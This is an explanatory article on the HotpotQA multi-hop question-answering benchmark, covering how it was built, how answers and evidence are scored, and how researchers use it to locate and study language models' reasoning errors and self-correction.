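# Using the HotpotQA benchmark to test whether language models detect and correct their own reasoning errors

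## What is HotpotQA, and what does it ask of a model?

HotpotQA is a set of 112,779 English questions, most of which a reader can answer only by combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford University and the Université de Montréal published it in 2018 as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing question-answering systems. Each question comes with a short reference answer and a list of the sentences its writer used to reach that answer. Since 2023, researchers have also used HotpotQA to test whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can notice and correct errors in its own reasoning.

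HotpotQA consists of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from more than one document. Each step is called a hop. A question usually has an intermediate result that can be right or wrong separately from the final answer, so it's possible to identify the step where a model made an error. This makes the questions better suited to testing whether models detect and correct their own reasoning errors than a single-step question such as the capital of France, where there is little reasoning to examine.

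*HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives an example about rock bands. A member of the band Mother Love Bone died shortly before the release of its album "Apple", and the question is which band he had belonged to earlier. The evidence is in two paragraphs, with their sentences numbered from 1 to 8. The first hop is to identify the member as Andrew Wood. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone names Wood as the frontman (sentence 6) and records that he died days before the scheduled release of "Apple" (sentence 7). The answer, Malfunkshun, comes from the other paragraph, which describes "Return to Olympus" as that band's only album (sentence 1) and names Wood as the band's lead singer (sentence 2).

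Wood is the bridge entity, meaning the person, place or thing that the reader finds in the first hop and needs for the second. His name does not appear in the question. The question's author marked sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 as the supporting facts. Sentence 4 only introduces Mother Love Bone as a rock band from Seattle, so it is debatable whether the reasoning needs it.

### How the team built the dataset

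Good two-step questions were hard to collect. In pilot studies, the HotpotQA team gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but the workers couldn't ask a sensible two-step question about most of them. So the team took a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 October 2017, extracted every hyperlink in the first paragraph of every article, and built a directed graph with an edge from article *a* to article *b* wherever the first paragraph of *a* links to *b*. These links usually mark a real relation between two things, and first paragraphs contain many facts.

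Their example is the question of when the singer of Radiohead was born. A reader first has to identify the singer as Thom Yorke, whose article is the one the link leads to, and then find his date of birth. Not every linked article works as a bridge. Many pages link to articles on countries they have little in common with, and few crowd workers can write a good question about the IPv4 protocol. The team therefore picked 591 categories of popular pages by hand and sampled only links to pages in those categories.

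For each link, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the two opening paragraphs and wrote a question meant to require both. The worker then marked the supporting facts.

About a quarter of the draws went to comparison questions, which ask how two entities compare on some property. For these, the team compiled 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and showed workers two entries from the same list. A typical question is whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. The team also included yes-or-no questions because some comparisons can be answered from one article. For example, the Iron Maiden article is enough to answer whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, but answering whether the two bands are from the same country requires both articles.

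To see what kinds of reasoning they had collected, Yang and colleagues read 100 questions from the development and test sets:

| Kind of reasoning | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find a bridge entity, then answer a second question about it | 42% | The team of the player who was MVP of a 2015 college tournament |
| Compare two entities | 27% | Whether two rock bands had the same number of members |
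| Find the entity that satisfies several properties | 15% | The former Pittsburgh Pirate whose nickname was "The Cobra" |
| Infer a property of an entity through a bridge | 6% | The city of a Marine unit, by way of its air station |
| Other reasoning with more than two supporting facts | 2% | The towns that merged into a ward which gave a shop its name |
| One paragraph is enough | 6% | |
| Unanswerable | 2% | |

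Because the sample is only 100, the 42% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Still, the table shows that only about half the questions involve a bridge entity, although HotpotQA is often thought of as a set of chains. In a chain, a wrong bridge entity usually makes every later step wrong, whereas the two look-ups in a comparison question are independent, so an error in one doesn't affect the other.

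### Easy, medium and hard

Each question also carries a difficulty level, and the levels do not mean what a newcomer would guess.

"Easy" is really a judgement about the worker. Yang and colleagues took the most prolific workers, who between them had contributed more than 70% of the data, and read roughly three to ten questions from each. Where an overwhelming share of that handful needed only one of the two paragraphs, they moved everything the worker had written into the easy set. It holds 18,089 questions, mostly single-hop, though any particular one may still need both paragraphs. (The bonus schemes paid workers for the number of questions they produced, which may have had something to do with it.)

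The "medium" label depends on how well a model performed. The team ran a neural network based on the best designs of 2018 on the remaining 94,690 questions. They used three-fold cross-validation, which means training on two thirds of the questions, testing on the other third, and rotating until every question has been tested. The network answered 60% of them correctly and with high confidence, which the team measured by setting a threshold on the network's loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Those 56,814 questions form the medium set.

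The team labeled the remaining 37,876 questions "hard" and divided them at random into 15,661 for training, 7,405 for development and two test sets of 7,405 each. All development and test questions are therefore hard. The easy and medium questions appear only in the training data, so an experiment that reports results by difficulty level must have used training questions.

Hard questions do not have more hops than medium ones. When the team checked by hand, 93.3% of a medium sample and 92.0% of a development sample, which contains only hard questions, were multi-hop. "Cobra" questions, where the reader looks for one entity with several properties, made up 32% of the medium sample and 15% of the development sample, so they seem to have been comparatively easy for the 2018 network. Because the "hard" label records which questions that network failed to answer, it is weak evidence about what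 is difficult for a language model in 2026.

### What the model gets to read

The same question can be a test of reading, of searching or of memory, depending on what comes with it.

In the distractor setting, the model normally receives ten paragraphs in shuffled order. Two are the gold paragraphs, which the worker used to write the question. The other eight are irrelevant paragraphs that a search program retrieved from Wikipedia using the question as its query. The program ranked paragraphs by the words and word pairs they shared with the question, giving more weight to rare ones, so the distractors tend to look relevant. A few questions have fewer than ten paragraphs, so the 300 validation questions in *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) came with 2,971 paragraphs rather than 3,000.

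In the full wiki setting, the model must find the gold paragraphs itself among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, of which there are more than five million. Yang and colleagues' system narrowed these to at most 5,000 candidates, kept the ten that best matched the question, and passed those to the network trained on the distractor setting. Only about 56% of the gold paragraphs were among the final ten.

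Research on language models has added a third condition, closed-book, in which the model answers from memory with no documents. This would have made little sense in 2018, when the typical system copied a span of text from a paragraph. Models since trained on most of Wikipedia can often answer without documents. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a closed-book round first to learn which questions each model could answer without evidence.

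These conditions affect how much a model can correct by reviewing its answer. In the distractor setting, it can reread the supplied text. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) favours this setting because every question is answerable from that text, so it tests reasoning over the text. In the full wiki setting, retrieval may have missed the right paragraph, and rereading cannot fix that. A closed-book model has no text to reread. If it never learned who fronted Mother Love Bone, reviewing its answer will not supply the name, although it may catch a mistake in how it combined the facts it does know.

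A model may also answer from memory in the other two conditions, even when it is given ten paragraphs to read. Other researchers have rewritten HotpotQA questions to remove facts that a model could have memorised. Some answers are also out of date. The tournament player in the table is Buddy Hield, whose team in the 2017 copy of Wikipedia was the Sacramento Kings. He left the Kings in 2022, so a closed-book model with up-to-date knowledge would be marked wrong.

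### How answers are scored

HotpotQA takes its two main measures from earlier reading tests. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the model's answer is the same string as the reference after light normalisation, which removes capital letters, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Otherwise it is 0. Answer F1 gives partial credit and rests, as Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, explain, on the overlap in words between the two answers. Let *P* be the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and *R* the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. Then

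F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 can give a right answer and a wrong one the same score. If the reference is "Malfunkshun" and the model answers "the band Malfunkshun", normalisation leaves two words, one of which matches, so *P* is 1/2, *R* is 1 and F1 is 2/3. EM is 0, although no human marker would object to the answer. If the reference is "King Edward II" and the model answers "King Edward III", two words out of three match in each direction, so F1 is again 2/3, even though the model has named the wrong king. These errors may cancel out when averaged over thousands of questions, but a study of self-correction has to decide whether each answer was wrong in the first place.

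F1 is zero if either the model's answer or the reference answer is a bare "yes" or "no" and the two differ. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) still applies this rule. The benchmark also scores the sentences that the model picks out as evidence, both alone and jointly with the answer.

### What systems and people have scored

The 2018 network did badly, matching the reference answer on 45% of test questions in the distractor setting and 25% in the full wiki setting. Most of the drop between settings came from bridge questions, where EM on the development set fell from 43.41 to 19.76. EM on comparison questions fell only from 48.55 to 43.87, probably because they usually name both entities to search for. The network also had weaknesses besides search, since its EM on the development set reached only 51.95 even when it was given just the supporting facts, without distractors or surrounding text.

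To measure human performance, *HotpotQA* (2018) sampled 1,000 questions and had at least three more workers answer each. It then graded the original worker's answer against the new answer that matched it most closely.

Later systems trained on HotpotQA's own questions closed much of the gap. The most recent entry on the HotpotQA website's leaderboards dates from June 2024. Beam Retrieval, from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Tencent, was the best entry in the distractor setting, and AISO, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the best in the full wiki setting.

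| System | Questions | Answer EM | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 network | full wiki test set | 25.23 | 34.40 |
| 2018 network | distractor test set | 45.46 | 58.99 |
| 2018 network | human-comparison sample, with distractors | 60.88 | 68.99 |
| Crowd workers | human-comparison sample | 83.60 | 91.40 |
| AISO (May 2021) | full wiki test set | 67.46 | 80.52 |
| Beam Retrieval (August 2023) | distractor test set | 72.69 | 85.04 |

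The second and third rows are a reason to be careful when comparing numbers across this table, because the 2018 network scores 15 points higher on the sample that the team used for the human comparison. That sample has several reference answers to match instead of one, which probably accounts for much of the difference and means that Beam Retrieval's 72.69 and the workers' 83.60 are not directly comparable. The human figure also shows how strict EM is, since the paid workers who wrote and answered these questions failed to match one another's wording about one time in six. When the team instead counted, for each question, the worker whose answer agreed best with another worker's, EM rose to 96.80.

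General-purpose language models now do well on HotpotQA without special training for it. Zhou and colleagues gave fifteen systems the questions along with evidence that supported the right answer, and varied the instructions and the answer's position in the text. Across these variants, GPT-5.6 answered 84.7% to 89.8% of questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 87.6% to 90.5%. Small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, got between 70% and 79%. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.4% accuracy for three open models in the distractor setting, but that figure pools HotpotQA with two similar benchmarks and excludes questions whose evidence or reference answer was defective.

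None of these percentages belongs in the table above. Zhou and colleagues used their own evidence texts and their own answer-matching program. Chu and colleagues had people judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference string, and adds a second score from a language model judge. The substring rule accepts "the band Malfunkshun", but it would also accept "certainly not Malfunkshun". Recent work has moved away from EM because verbose models rarely reply with a bare name, so scores from 2018 and 2026 are not measured the same way.

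High accuracy leaves few errors to study. Evaluations often use a sample of about 500 questions, as *PhantomEnvironments* and *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* do. A model that answers 88% of those correctly leaves only 60 wrong answers for testing whether mistakes can be corrected.

### The vocabulary of self-correction

On the Mother Love Bone question, a model might get the first hop right by identifying Andrew Wood, then turn to the paragraph on "Return to Olympus" and get the second hop wrong by answering "Pearl Jam". The mistake is easy to make because the paragraph mentions Pearl Jam as the band of the man who released the album.

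Detection means noticing that there is an error. Localisation means finding the step that contains it, here the second hop. Correction means replacing the wrong answer with a right one. A model can do one of these without the others. It might flag "Pearl Jam" as doubtful but attribute the error to the wrong step and discard Andrew Wood, the correct part of its reasoning. It might also try again and answer "Malfunkshun" without having identified the earlier error. EM would then be 1, the same as for a model that had found its mistake and fixed it.

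Self-correction, in the broad sense, is any revision a model makes to its own earlier answer. Researchers often have the model write a reflection, a passage criticising that answer, before it tries again. The experiments differ most in what information the model has at that point. In intrinsic self-correction, it has only the question, its earlier work and perhaps an instruction to check that work. With no outside signal about whether the answer was right, it must detect any errors itself and may abandon a correct answer.

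With oracle feedback, the experimenter checks the model's answer against the reference answer. The experimenter may tell the model that "Pearl Jam" was wrong, or may tell it nothing and use the result only to decide which questions get another attempt. In both cases the model doesn't have to detect the error itself, and if only wrong answers are sent back for revision, it can't change a right answer to a wrong one. Oracle feedback requires someone to have the correct answer already, which is always the case on a benchmark but seldom the case when a person asks a model something they don't know.

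## How can a wrong answer be traced to the step that failed?

The sentences that HotpotQA's question writers marked give a researcher something to compare a model's reasoning with. Suppose a model gets the Mother Love Bone question wrong. It may have picked the wrong musician, or picked the right one and then named the wrong band. It may never have received the paragraph it needed. Or it may have found the right band and phrased the answer in a way that exact match rejects. The reasoning text usually helps to separate these cases, as in these invented examples:

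| What failed | What the model writes | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | The member was Stone Gossard, who had played in Green River | Green River |
| Second hop | The member was Andrew Wood, whose earlier band was Pearl Jam | Pearl Jam |
| Retrieval | The member was Andrew Wood, but no document covers his earlier career | Unknown, or a guess |
| Answer form | The member was Andrew Wood, who had sung in Malfunkshun | The Seattle band Malfunkshun |

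The first-hop error is the hardest to spot. Gossard played in Green River and then Mother Love Bone, so everything the model writes about his career is true. A reader can find the error only by going back to the question, which asks about a member who died. *THOR* (2026) describes the same pattern using a question about which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. A model that confuses the author with someone connected to the film will look up that person instead, and each later step will be consistent with the wrong premise.

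In the second-hop error, the right name is already in the text, so the mistake must come after it. A retrieval failure can look like a second-hop error from the reasoning alone, since a model without the needed paragraph may guess a band from memory. Researchers can easily confirm a retrieval failure without reading the reasoning, by checking whether the model received both gold paragraphs. The answer-form error has no failed step to find, because both hops are right and the only fault is two extra words in the answer.

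A model can also go wrong before the first hop, by splitting the question badly. *Locate Then Ask* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about the city where a Marine unit is located. An earlier system split it into "Which Marine Air Control Group 28?" and a question about the unit's city. It never asked for the unit's base, which is the bridge entity, and it got the answer wrong. The paper's own system picks supporting sentences for each hop before it writes the sub-question.

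### Scoring the evidence together with the answer

Systems entered on HotpotQA can also list the sentences that support their answer. Support precision, *P*sup, is the share of the listed sentences that the question's writer had marked. Support recall, *R*sup, is the share of the marked sentences that the system listed. *HotpotQA* multiplies these by the precision and recall of the answer's words:

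*P*joint = *P*ans × *P*sup

*R*joint = *R*ans × *R*sup

Joint F1 = 2 × *P*joint × *R*joint / (*P*joint + *R*joint)

Joint EM is 1 only if the answer and the list of sentences both match exactly.

Suppose a model answers "Malfunkshun" and lists sentences 1, 2, 4 and 5 as support, while the question's writer marked 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Three of the model's four sentences are correct, so support precision is 0.75. It listed three of the five marked sentences, so support recall is 0.6. The answer's precision and recall are both 1, so joint F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35, or 0.67. Joint EM is 0 because the two lists differ. If the model answered "the band Malfunkshun" with the same evidence, joint precision would fall to 0.375 and joint F1 to 0.46.

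A list of sentences 1, 6, 7 and 8 would also get 0.67, but it leaves out sentence 2, the only one that connects Wood to Malfunkshun. The list 1, 2, 4, 5 leaves out sentences 6 and 7, which identify Wood as the frontman who died just before the release of "Apple". Because both lists get the same score, a researcher has to look at which sentences are missing to find the failing hop.

Joint F1 is even less useful when the answer is wrong. A model that lists all five marked sentences and answers "Pearl Jam" has a support F1 of 1, but its answer F1 and joint F1 are both 0. The separate support and answer scores suggest that the model found the right evidence and misread it, but a model that found nothing would also have a joint F1 of 0.

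Schuff and colleagues object more generally to this kind of scoring. In the outputs of two systems, they found some answers that came from sentences the system had not listed, and some listed sentences that had nothing to do with the answer. They also point out that a system can show clearly why it reached a wrong answer, which is what a person checking it needs, and still score zero because the reference explains only the right answer.

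One proposed test is to delete sentences and see whether the answer changes. For a 2019 system, removing up to four of the sentences it had listed as evidence changed 77% of its answers, while removing up to four other sentences changed 16%. So nearly a quarter of its answers stayed the same when some or all of the evidence meant to explain them was removed.

Schuff and colleagues then had 40 people judge whether three systems' answers to 25 questions were right, using the systems' explanations. People judged least accurately with the system that had the highest joint F1 and most accurately with the one that had the lowest. This is suggestive, but with only three systems, the two rankings would be exactly reversed by chance one time in six. The argument about wrong answers is stronger because it follows from the formula.

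### Changing what the model receives

A researcher who suspects a particular step can test the suspicion by changing the model's input and running it again.

The simplest change is to give the model only the gold paragraphs. If it then answers correctly, its problem was finding the evidence. Removing the distractors raised the 2018 network's exact-match score on the development set only slightly, from 44.44 to 48.38.

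For a language model working from memory, evidence matters far more. Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023), in *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 200 HotpotQA questions without documents, then repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with the gold evidence. Two people sorted the wrong answers by hand:

| Kind of error | GPT-3.5, from memory | GPT-3.5, with evidence | GPT-4, from memory |
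|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or false fact | 46 | 6 | 37 |
| Misread question | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Too general or too specific | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Faulty inference from known facts | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| All wrong answers | 70 | 14 | 51 |

The evidence removed 40 of the 46 factual errors but only two of the seven faulty inferences. One of those inferences was that Muse has more members than The Raconteurs, and it appeared right next to the correct figures of three for Muse and four for The Raconteurs.

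Zheng and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for each missing fact separately. In one case, it couldn't name the event that ended the period of Korean history in which the painter Chang Ucchin was born. After they asked for his date of birth, it answered the original question. Only six of the 46 factual errors were like this one, where the model had the fact but failed to recall it. In the other 40, it apparently didn't have the fact.

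#### Asking each hop as its own question

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, extended this idea to 1,000 bridge questions. One question asks what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The first sub-question asks for the film ("End of Days"), and the second asks what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for "End of Days". Because the second sub-question already names the correct film, which is the bridge entity, a mistake on the first can't affect the answer to the second.

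A program generated the sub-questions and predicted the bridge entity from the titles of the two gold paragraphs. People then corrected the results, which was necessary because the program's rule could select the wrong entity. On the Mother Love Bone question, it would select "Mother Love Bone", which the question already names, instead of Andrew Wood.

Tang and colleagues tested three systems of the time, called DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA. Their results, recalculated here as shares of each system's wrong answers, look like this:

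| Sub-questions | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First right, second wrong | 41% | 50% | 48% |
| First wrong, second right | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Both wrong | 39% | 32% | 32% |
| Both right | 12% | 8% | 8% |

The second hop appears to be the main source of error, but some of the failures that exact match records there are right answers worded differently from the reference. The second sub-question has the same reference answer as the full question, so such an answer is marked wrong on both. When Tang and colleagues accepted close matches, the number of questions in the top row fell by roughly a third for each system.

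The bottom row is small for these systems, which copied their answers from the text. It was much larger for Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), Llama 2 answered both sub-questions correctly but got the full question wrong in 25% of cases, about half of all its wrong answers. In 10.7% of cases, it got the full question right despite getting a sub-question wrong. The grading was also looser, with any F1 above 0.5 counting as right, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

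Researchers call this failure the compositionality gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work on the inner layers of language models, which found that a model can retrieve the right bridge entity but often fails to use it in later layers. This kind of error is hard to self-correct because both hops are right when tested separately, so a reviewer who checks the facts one by one will find nothing to fix.

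#### Correcting the bridge entity

A third test is to replace the bridge entity in the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the model wrote "Stone Gossard", the researcher substitutes "Andrew Wood". If the answer then changed from "Green River" to "Malfunkshun", that would suggest that the first hop caused the error.

However, a second attempt may succeed for other reasons. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) studied this problem by planting errors at known locations. As models searched for evidence over several hops, they changed one fact, sometimes the bridge entity, in the text retrieved at a chosen hop and let the model continue. When the final answer was wrong, they applied several methods for finding the altered hop.

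In 51 failed runs on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a similar benchmark with questions of two to four hops, the planted error was at the second hop. The methods found it this often:

| Method | Correct hop named |
|---|---|
| Pick the earliest hop whose evidence lacks the answer's words | 0% |
| Have a language model read the whole trace | 49% |
| Repair one hop, keep the others as they were | 59% |
| Repair one hop, rerun everything after it | 14% |

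The difference between 49% and 59% could be chance, but the 14% probably results from the order of the repairs. The method starts by repairing the first hop and then reruns everything after it, which also replaces the corrupted evidence at the second hop. The answer comes out right, so the method attributes the error to the first hop. A researcher who corrects a bridge entity should therefore also rerun the model from the same point without the correction, to see how often it recovers anyway.

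All four methods had the reference answer, but the best one still named the wrong hop, or no hop, in two out of five cases. Finding an error's source from the trace is therefore hard even for a reader who knows the answer is wrong.

Another check takes less compute because it needs no rerun. *HybridResearcher* (2026), a study of research agents on data other than HotpotQA, searched each run for two strings, the bridge entity and the right answer. In about 15% of runs, the right answer appeared in a search result but never entered the model's reasoning. In about 18%, it entered the reasoning but the model submitted a different answer. For the Mother Love Bone question, the strings would be "Andrew Wood" and "Malfunkshun". The check wouldn't work for yes-or-no questions because "yes" and "no" are too common to trace.

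### What people found when they labelled the errors

The best-known hand analysis of HotpotQA errors is by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They ran PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, in two ways. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote out its reasoning from memory. With ReAct, the method they were introducing, it alternated between reasoning and searching Wikipedia. EM was similar, at 29.4 for chain of thought and 27.4 for ReAct. They then drew 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method and labelled all 200 by hand. The wrong ones divided as follows:

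| Kind of failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in a loop | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | n/a |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

With about 50 answers in each column, these shares have margins of error of up to 14 points. The difference in invented facts is far too large to be chance. ReAct eliminated invented facts, but about as large a share of its errors came from bad searches and from loops in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

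Under both methods, more than a quarter of the answers marked wrong were right. One was "Psych", for which the reference answer was "Psych is an American detective comedy-drama". If an experiment sends such answers back for correction, the model has no error to fix.

The labels give the type of failure rather than the hop where it happened, and they can hide where the problem was. In one faulty chain of thought, the model was asked whether Danny Green or James Worthy is older. It gave the right birth years, 1987 and 1961, but concluded that Green is older, so only the comparison failed. Another question asks for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics. ReAct looked up Amos Tversky and answered "Israeli". Yao and colleagues classified this as a wording problem because the reference answer gives a dual nationality. But the game is usually credited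 to Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, who did not include Tversky, so this seems to be a first-hop error that happened to lead to nearly the right answer.

*PRISM* (2025) tested a retrieval system built from language models and found that bridge questions made up 90.4% of the HotpotQA questions with retrieval failures and 83.8% of those where the answer didn't match. These high shares partly reflect the makeup of the dataset, since about three quarters of the draws used to build it were for bridge questions.

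Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) came closest to a hop-by-hop account in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*. They tested six reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, on HotpotQA and two similar benchmarks. The models, now several generations old, were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Annotators counted a hop each time a model drew on a new document. They compared this count with the number the question needed and recorded whether the hops were correct.

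The annotation scheme took three attempts. The first had four labels, including "faulty", and the annotators couldn't agree on how to apply them. The final version has seven categories, which distinguish, for example, irrelevant hops before the required ones from irrelevant hops after them.

Extra hops were the most common problem across models and benchmarks, and they were most concentrated in HotpotQA. Irrelevant hops early in the reasoning led to wrong answers more often than irrelevant hops at the end. On comparison questions, models tended to explore both entities even when one was enough. None of the four errors on the Mother Love Bone question is an extra hop, but a model might find Malfunkshun in two hops, keep reading about Gossard's record label, and change its answer to Pearl Jam. This matters for self-correction because an instruction to check the answer encourages extra hops.

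Yadav and colleagues also marked answers with repetitive or needless reasoning, which they call overthinking. On HotpotQA, the rate ranged from 12.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 41.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 22.7%.

Because labelling could take four minutes per answer on the hardest benchmark, the researchers tried using GPT-4.1 mini to do it. Its labels agreed with the human ones on 65% to 76% of HotpotQA answers, depending on which model had written them. Anyone who relies on such a judge to locate reasoning failures should expect it to disagree with a person on about one in every three or four answers.

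### What the marked sentences leave out

The supporting facts are an unordered set of sentences. The list 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, for example, doesn't show that sentences 6 and 7 belong to the first hop and sentence 2 to the second. A researcher has to match sentences to hops, and doing this for thousands of questions requires either reading a lot of them by hand or using a program that will be unreliable.

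People also disagree about which sentences belong in the set. The crowd workers' answers matched 83.6% of the time, but both their answers and their full lists of sentences matched only 52.3% of the time. On the Mother Love Bone question, a careful reader who leaves out the debatable sentence 4 gets a support F1 of 0.89 and a support EM of 0. Treating every departure from the marked list as a reasoning error would therefore produce many false alarms.

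A sentence can also contain more than one fact. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, use the Mother Love Bone question as an example. Sentence 1 states that "Return to Olympus" is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. They consider only the second fact part of the reasoning, so a system can pick the right sentence because of the wrong fact.

To fix this, Inoue and colleagues had crowd workers write out the reasoning as derivation steps, which are short statements that each link two entities by a relation, such as "Andrew Wood / is lead singer of / Malfunkshun". They chose 45 workers from 256 applicants, and three different workers each wrote a derivation for every question. The dataset covers 4,588 HotpotQA questions. When other workers saw a question and a derivation without the articles, a majority judged that they could answer from the derivation in 95.2%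 of cases. The derivations are therefore much more useful for locating an error than a list of sentences.

A program scores a system's derivation by pairing its steps with the reference steps so that their total similarity is as high as possible. It measures how similar the paired phrases are by counting the letters that differ. Suppose a system produces three steps with similarity scores of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, and the reference has five steps. The scores add up to 1.9, so precision is 1.9/3, or 0.63, and recall is 1.9/5, or 0.38.

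Valid wording varies so much that competent human derivations reach an F1 of only 75.6 against three references and 69.0 against one. The score also counts differing letters, so it would barely penalize a derivation that names "King Edward II" instead of "King Edward III", a difference of one letter in fifteen characters. R4C's derivations are still unordered sets of steps. The order is easier to recover because consecutive steps usually share an entity, but the score ignores it.

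*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) repeats the objection that choosing sentences doesn't test reasoning, and adds that R4C is too small to train a system on. Researchers who need labelled steps have since used other benchmarks. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) used MuSiQue, which includes sub-questions, their answers and the links between them. They first gave models the sub-questions and answers and asked only for the links, then withheld the answers, and finally withheld the sub-questions as well.

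When given the sub-questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified which steps depended on which with an F1 of 0.99, but its answers to the individual steps scored 0.70. GPT-5 scored 0.98 and 0.47 on the same two measures. Both models had more trouble answering the steps than identifying the dependencies, although the answer score counts words shared with the reference answer and so also penalises wordy answers.

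Every method that relies on a model's written reasoning assumes that the reasoning influenced the answer. Liu and colleagues treat the written steps as the model's output rather than a record of its hidden process, and Yadav and colleagues cite evidence that models often write reasoning to fit an answer they have already reached. The bridge-entity test gives a partial check. If a researcher changes "Stone Gossard" to "Andrew Wood" in the written step and the model still answers "Green River", the name probably didn't lead to the answer, and correcting that step won't fix the model's error.

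## Does a right answer show that the model made both hops?

A model can get a two-hop question right after making only one hop, or neither. An experiment on self-correction misses these errors if it grades only the final answer. Suppose a model is asked for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died, and it writes that the member was Stone Gossard and that his earlier band was Malfunkshun. Both statements are false, but Malfunkshun is the right answer, so the grader records no error. If the model reviews its work and writes that Gossard is still alive, the criticism is correct but looks like a false alarm in the results. If the model instead correctly writes that Gossard came from Green River and changes its answer to match, the grader records that the review replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

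According to *HotpotQA*, few questions can be answered from one paragraph. The share was 6% in a sample of development and test questions, and 2% in a second sample of 100 medium and hard training questions. Later researchers tested whether a model could find the answer in the ten paragraphs it receives without using both gold ones, and they reported much higher figures.

### A question with a shortcut

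One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The first hop is to read the paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve, which names the bonobo. The second is to read the paragraph on the bonobo, which gives the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee".

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) prints all ten paragraphs for this question. The search program matched words such as "réserve naturelle", so the eight distractors are about places, including nature reserves in France and the Caribbean, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana and some small islands. Goats and tortoises get a passing mention, but only one paragraph is about an animal, and it contains the words "formerly called". A model can therefore pick out "pygmy chimpanzee" without reading about the reserve, and it could get full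 marks even if it wrongly wrote that the reserve protects gorillas.

Whether a question needs two hops depends on both its wording and the paragraphs that come with it. If one distractor had described another animal with a former name, the model would have needed the first hop to choose between the two animals.

### Models that cannot combine paragraphs

To find out how common such shortcuts are, researchers built models that could not combine evidence and counted how many questions the models still got right.

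In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained two small networks to pick the sentence containing the answer. The networks scored each sentence against the question without seeing any other sentence. The weaker one picked a correct sentence for 45.4% of HotpotQA questions and the stronger one for 57.2%, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A single sentence describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, so a model can find that sentence just by matching words in the question.

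These percentages probably overestimate the share of questions that can be answered from one sentence, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers and the networks didn't have to choose among them.

Min and colleagues' model did have to give the answer. They had BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, read each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer was the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model reached an F1 of 67.08 on the development set, when the best published system had 69.76 on the test set. It still scored 52.13 when they cut each question to five words, starting at the question word. The bonobo question, for example, becomes "What is the former name".

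People can also answer many bridge questions without the gold paragraph needed for the first hop. Graduate students scored an F1 of 87.37 on 200 bridge questions when they had all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.06 without that paragraph.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What the question needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology |
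| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35% | The government position of the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% | The release date of a Poison album |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% | |

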